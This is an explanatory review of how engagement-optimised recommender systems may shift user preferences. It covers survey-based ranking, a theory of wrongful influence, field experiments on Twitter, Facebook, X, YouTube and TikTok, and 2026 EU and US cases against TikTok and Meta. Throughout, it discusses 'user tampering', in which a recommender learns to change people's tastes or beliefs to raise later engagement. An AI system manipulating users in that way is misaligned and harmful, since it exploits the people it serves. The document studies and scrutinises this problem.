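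Random surveys do have an advantage over buttons such as "see less like this", because the platform can choose whom to survey. Few people use the buttons, and those who do are self-selected.

According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Of the videos that Facebook's earlier rules had identified as matching a user's interests, only 48.3% did so according to the surveys. A small model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. It takes the main ranking model's predictions of clicks, likes and so on as inputs, and its output modestly boosts or demotes videos.

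In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are large changes for a mature service. But a third or more of the videos the model picks out still don't match people's interests. The model also relies heavily on predictions of engagement, so it may work less well for people whose clicks differ in unusual ways from what they want.

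Other companies have run similar tests on short videos. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a ranking method called EASQ, which improved questionnaire answers, watch time and a seven-day retention measure in a one-week test. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) focuses on bias in such satisfaction data, and adding its correction to EASQ produced further gains.

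A week is too short to tell whether people come to regret their viewing. *SaFRO* (2026) reports a longer test, in which 10% of Kuaishou's search traffic used a satisfaction-aware ranking for two months. The comparison ranking also used reinforcement learning, but to optimise engagement. Users of the new ranking rephrased their searches less often and had higher retention, and the retention gap was still growing after 60 days. Search is a favourable case, though, because people arrive with a purpose and a rephrased query is a fairly clear sign that the results didn't serve it.

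Companies often use engagement to judge whether they have improved satisfaction. *MTRec* (2025) trains a model of users' hidden satisfaction because a click does not mean a user liked the video, but its live test measured average viewing time, which rose by about 7%. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewing time could have risen because the videos were better or because they were harder to stop watching.

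Satisfaction and engagement rose together in the tests that measured both. The two may be well aligned on these services. The result may also reflect selection, because a change that made people happier but less active would be less likely to launch, and perhaps less likely to appear in a paper. Cunningham and colleagues add that ranking changes can affect how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but rarely change broad measures like well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect.

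Surveys address the conflict between what users click and what they want better than they address steering, because survey answers, like clicks, come from the person as they are now. Someone whom a service has turned into a conspiracy theorist would honestly report that a conspiracy video matched their interests very well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the wording of a question changes the result. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures give the same information.

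### Which changes are wrongful

A service that knew a user's preferences perfectly would still not know which changes to those preferences to avoid. Schools, therapists and friends change what people want, often for the better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* assumes the designer knows every set of preferences a person might have and how each one arises, then compares eight objectives the system could pursue.

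The table shows them applied to the steering example with a discount factor of 0.9. Click rates stand in for how much the user values items, and neutral items stand in for having no system.

| Preferences that count | Does the service steer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those at each moment | Yes | Favours making people easier to please |
| Those at the end | Yes | Ignores any objections people had beforehand |
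| Those at the start | No | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the system | No | Gives up on helping people improve on that |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | No | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Those at the next step only | No | Can still favour clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
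| All of them, with none worse off than without the system | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging by a person's initial preferences can push them to change, even though it seems the safest way to respect their wishes. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

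The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ to the person with preferences $\theta$. A policy is acceptable only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

and among acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for one $\theta$ without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome.

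The result depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. In the steering example, a stream of partisan items is worth 3.0 to the original user and 6.0 to the changed one, while neutral items are worth 4.0 to both. Steering fails against a baseline of neutral items, because the original user is worse off, but passes against an empty screen, which is worth 0 to both. Carroll and colleagues make a similar choice when they use random recommendations to define natural drift.

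The remedies also differ in how they treat unintended influence. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people without adding an incentive to keep them the same, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. For example, a news service might report a real scandal that turns readers against a politician they used to support. A path-specific objective does not penalize the service for this change, but a penalty on preference shift does, unless readers would have heard the news anyway.

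This example suggests that how a change came about matters, as well as which preferences it started from and led to. Kanwal and Tran, who take this view, note that societies deliberately shape some preferences, through moral education or campaigns against smoking, and that people's existing preferences may result from addiction, misinformation or unequal power. They would judge an AI system by how a person's values change over time, including whether the person endorses the changes on reflection and whether the changes rest on accurate beliefs.

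A recommender's state contains almost no information that would answer these questions. The record of someone persuaded by a good argument can look just like that of someone worn down by repetition. Similarly, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges that its mathematics can score what happens to a person but cannot directly express whether the person wanted to be changed. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count. But if doing nothing is the only policy acceptable to every version of the user, it suggests asking whether anyone should build the system.

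## 2021 to 2026: evidence from real platforms, and the response of courts and regulators

The evidence that recommenders can learn to steer people comes mostly from simulated users. Three claims need separate tests on real platforms: that feeds amplify some kinds of content, showing people more of it than they would otherwise see; that feeds cause preference shifts; and that systems have learned user tampering, which means causing those shifts to increase later reward. A feed could amplify angry posts without changing anyone's views, or change views without having learned that doing so increases later reward.

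### What engagement ranking amplifies

When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it left a random group of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, compared this group of nearly two million daily users with users of the ranked feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking extended the reach of mainstream right politicians more than that of mainstream left politicians. The comparison could not show why this happened or whether readers changed their minds.

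*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed before the person saw them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order.

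The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
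| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the service. Milli and colleagues had expected ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions that bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

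The researchers also re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents.

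This is strong evidence of amplification, although the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The true effect could be larger, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so ranking partly shapes the chronological feed too. The evidence of a preference shift is much weaker, because people gave their opinion of their opponents straight after reading each tweet, and the study didn't test whether those opinions lasted.

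### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Andrew Guess and colleagues looked for lasting changes in an experiment during the 2020 US election, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. They gave a random group on each platform a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

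In a related experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a random group of Facebook users. They found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

These null results make it unlikely that ranking has a large effect on most people's politics within three months. They don't rule out slower changes or changes that reach everyone at once. As Milli and colleagues point out, ranking may affect what people choose to post, and an experiment that changes the feed for only some users can't measure that. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later noted that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking to limit untrustworthy news around the election, so the comparison was with an unusual version of Facebook.

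An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests another reason for the null results. Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran it in 2023 and published it in 2026 as *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The opposite switch had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility towards the other party.

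Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference partly to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after leaving the feed. In a Markov decision process, the list of followed accounts is part of the user state, and recommendations change it. An experiment that switches ranking off starts with users whose state has already been shaped by ranking, so it may show no effect even if ranking changed people when they first used it. Most people in the Facebook experiment had probably used a ranked feed for years.

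*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, describes a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

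This is direct evidence of a preference shift, though a small one that may not last. Together with the finding that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile tweets, it suggests that engagement ranking should make people slightly more hostile to the other party. Gauthier and colleagues looked for this effect over seven weeks and did not find it. The effect may be too small for their experiment to detect, or X's usual ranking may change the number of hostile posts by less than the extension did.

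### Audits with simulated accounts

A simulated account is a program that plays videos according to fixed rules and records what the recommender offers next. It can measure amplification but not shifts in user preferences, because it has no preferences.

Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many had suspected that recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. In 2024 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested the recommender's effect by giving programs the viewing histories of real users. Some programs then copied what those users went on to watch, while others only followed recommendations. Following recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average than copying the users' choices, especially for users who had watched the most partisan content.

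When a bot with a partisan viewing history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos. The homepage changed more slowly. The sidebar seems to have used a state representation dominated by recent viewing, similar to the recency bias Chang and colleagues measured in their recommender.

Audits of TikTok were less reassuring. Amnesty International ran accounts that posed as children and engaged with videos about mental health. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that in less than an hour, some accounts went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including videos about suicidal thoughts. This shows what the feed can recommend when an account keeps watching, but not how many children would keep watching or how the videos would affect them.

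### Why no study has tested for user tampering

X's ranking could have changed people's opinions even if those changes did not increase engagement. If conservative posts attracted more engagement from the start, a myopic recommender would show more of them and change some readers' opinions as a side effect. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, this is user tampering only if the system would have recommended something else had its recommendations not affected preferences. None of these experiments can test that, because they compare feeds without examining why the system learned to produce them.

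A platform could get better evidence of tampering by training two copies of its recommender on the same data, one to maximise the next response and the other to maximise engagement over a month. If the long-run copy showed people items they didn't yet like, and their tastes then moved towards content that engaged them more, that would suggest tampering but not prove it, since the copy might have shown the same items to learn about the users. The live tests of long-run methods at YouTube and Kuaishou measured engagement and retention, not changes in taste or belief.

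Platforms also have data that could help measure harm. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg had reported. According to the review, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned these users at random, comparing them with other users could show how much the changes helped.

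### The European case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, says the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and that endless repetition can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

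Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case rests on two duties in the Act. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did neither adequately.

Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes much of the Commission's press release, IP/26/2361. According to the release, the algorithm treats watching or liking a video about weight loss as a sign of interest and recommends more. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's stated choice. The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed left too much similar content.

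The complaint concerns how TikTok infers a user's hidden state, as well as amplification and its effects on mental health. Someone may linger on a video about dieting because they enjoy it or because it upsets them, and viewing time alone can't distinguish the two. The Commission has not alleged that TikTok's system learned to make people sad because sad people watch more, and a myopic recommender could create the same rabbit holes.

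Commission officials told journalists that they had examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as diaries of what people eat in a day, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. According to Martin, one official said they did not need "access to the exact algorithm". The officials have kept their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This also makes it hard for outside researchers to judge how strong the evidence is.

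The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time would change what the system optimises, which few other official measures have attempted. But explicit signals are scarce, since few people use buttons such as "see less like this". TikTok could still use likes, but a person who likes sad videos could still get more of them. The Twitter audit also suggests that ranking by stated preferences can reduce how much people see from their political opponents.

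The European Commission's separate preliminary finding of February 2026 covered TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as its personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo. In July the Commission issued another preliminary finding, on the protection of minors.

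In response to the November finding, TikTok said that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, and that users directly control what they see. Dittmer wrote on 16 November that the company still had to respond formally. TikTok may inspect the evidence before the Commission decides, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In September the Commission had proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

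### The cases against Meta

In the United States, the largest cases have concerned Meta's treatment of young users, and most of the resulting measures do not change its ranking algorithm. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. The verdict concerned Meta's statements to consumers, so it did not establish how the recommender affects them.

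In a second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered, without a jury, whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers harms such as pollution. On 6 August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay 567 million dollars into a fund for teenagers' mental health. He also ordered it to limit teenagers' monthly use, restrict notifications and tighten controls on contact with adults for five years. Meta had argued that it hadn't interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air or water, and that young people in the state also use other platforms. It said it would appeal.

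New Mexico's attorney general had also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. The judge did not order any, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report. He thought such an order could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech and with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

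Other states had sued Meta in federal court, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A trial began in Oakland on 18 August, but Meta settled with 47 states and several territories eight days later. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and the trial ended without a finding on whether its recommender harms children.

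The settlement lets teenagers choose a chronological feed that is not personalised. Most of its other terms concern how and when they use the apps, though it leaves infinite scroll in place. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no push notifications during school hours.

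In the 2020 election experiment, adults given a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram but saw more untrustworthy content. The chronological option might have similar effects on teenagers, but they will have to choose it themselves, so those who find it hardest to stop scrolling may be the least likely to switch. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law brings cases against technology companies, objected that the settlement relies on parents and leaves the default algorithms in place (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

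An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. This access could produce better evidence than researchers can collect with browser extensions, but one expert quoted by Bansal and Hendrix expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the public would learn little about whether the changes worked.

Under its settlement with the states, Meta will pay at least $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. In September TikTok settled with Alabama for $116 million, plus another $184 million if enough other states settle. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) considers the product changes in TikTok's settlement weak compared with Meta's. European officials said that TikTok's settlement does not go as deep into the recommender as their own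 case. As of 11 November, Texas had settled with Meta separately for $1 billion, and Florida was still suing. Lawsuits against Meta by individuals and school districts also remain unresolved.

### California's law on feeds and the free-speech objection

California's SB 976 bars platforms from using minors' past behaviour to personalise their feeds unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. From 2027, platforms will have to assess which of their users are minors.

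Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to suspend these rules. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treats a platform's choices about what content to allow as protected speech. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, the day before the New Mexico order. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, reports his reasoning that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans self-harm content, but not when it shows cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them.

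The mirror comparison best fits a myopic recommender, which only predicts the next response. Unlike a mirror, X's ranked feed changed whom people followed and some of what they believed. A system that plans for later reward is even less like a mirror. These differences don't refute the judge's argument, because software can influence people without expressing anyone's opinion.

Prediction may be hard to separate from editorial judgement. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy, and Kuaishou reduced the reward for clips from content farms. Both companies' systems predict what people will watch, but they also reflect a view of what people should see. A court would have to decide whether such a feed is expressive as a whole, or whether a state can restrict only the personalised part.

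The Meta settlement raises a different free-speech question because the company agreed to it. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the settlement includes speech restrictions that states could not impose directly. Keller adds that private deals give users, including children, no real opportunity to challenge the terms. She also knows of no precedent for a company paying states extra if they impose its terms on its competitors.

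Weiland (2026), in *No, the Meta Settlement Isn't a First Amendment Problem*, replies that companies have used the First Amendment for years to attack ordinary consumer protection laws, and sees the criticism of the settlement as part of that trend. This reply is stronger for rules on time limits and notifications, which apply regardless of content, than for rules about which posts are suitable for teenagers.

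The settlement also reduces privacy. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Meta will have to estimate the age of all its users, including adults, and collect and keep more information about teenagers. In *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026), he also worries that attorneys general could use the terms on "age inappropriate content" to restrict information about sexuality and reproductive health.

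Davila's preliminary ruling allows California to enforce SB 976 while the companies' challenge continues. He found that they were unlikely to win their free-speech claim, but he did not decide the case.
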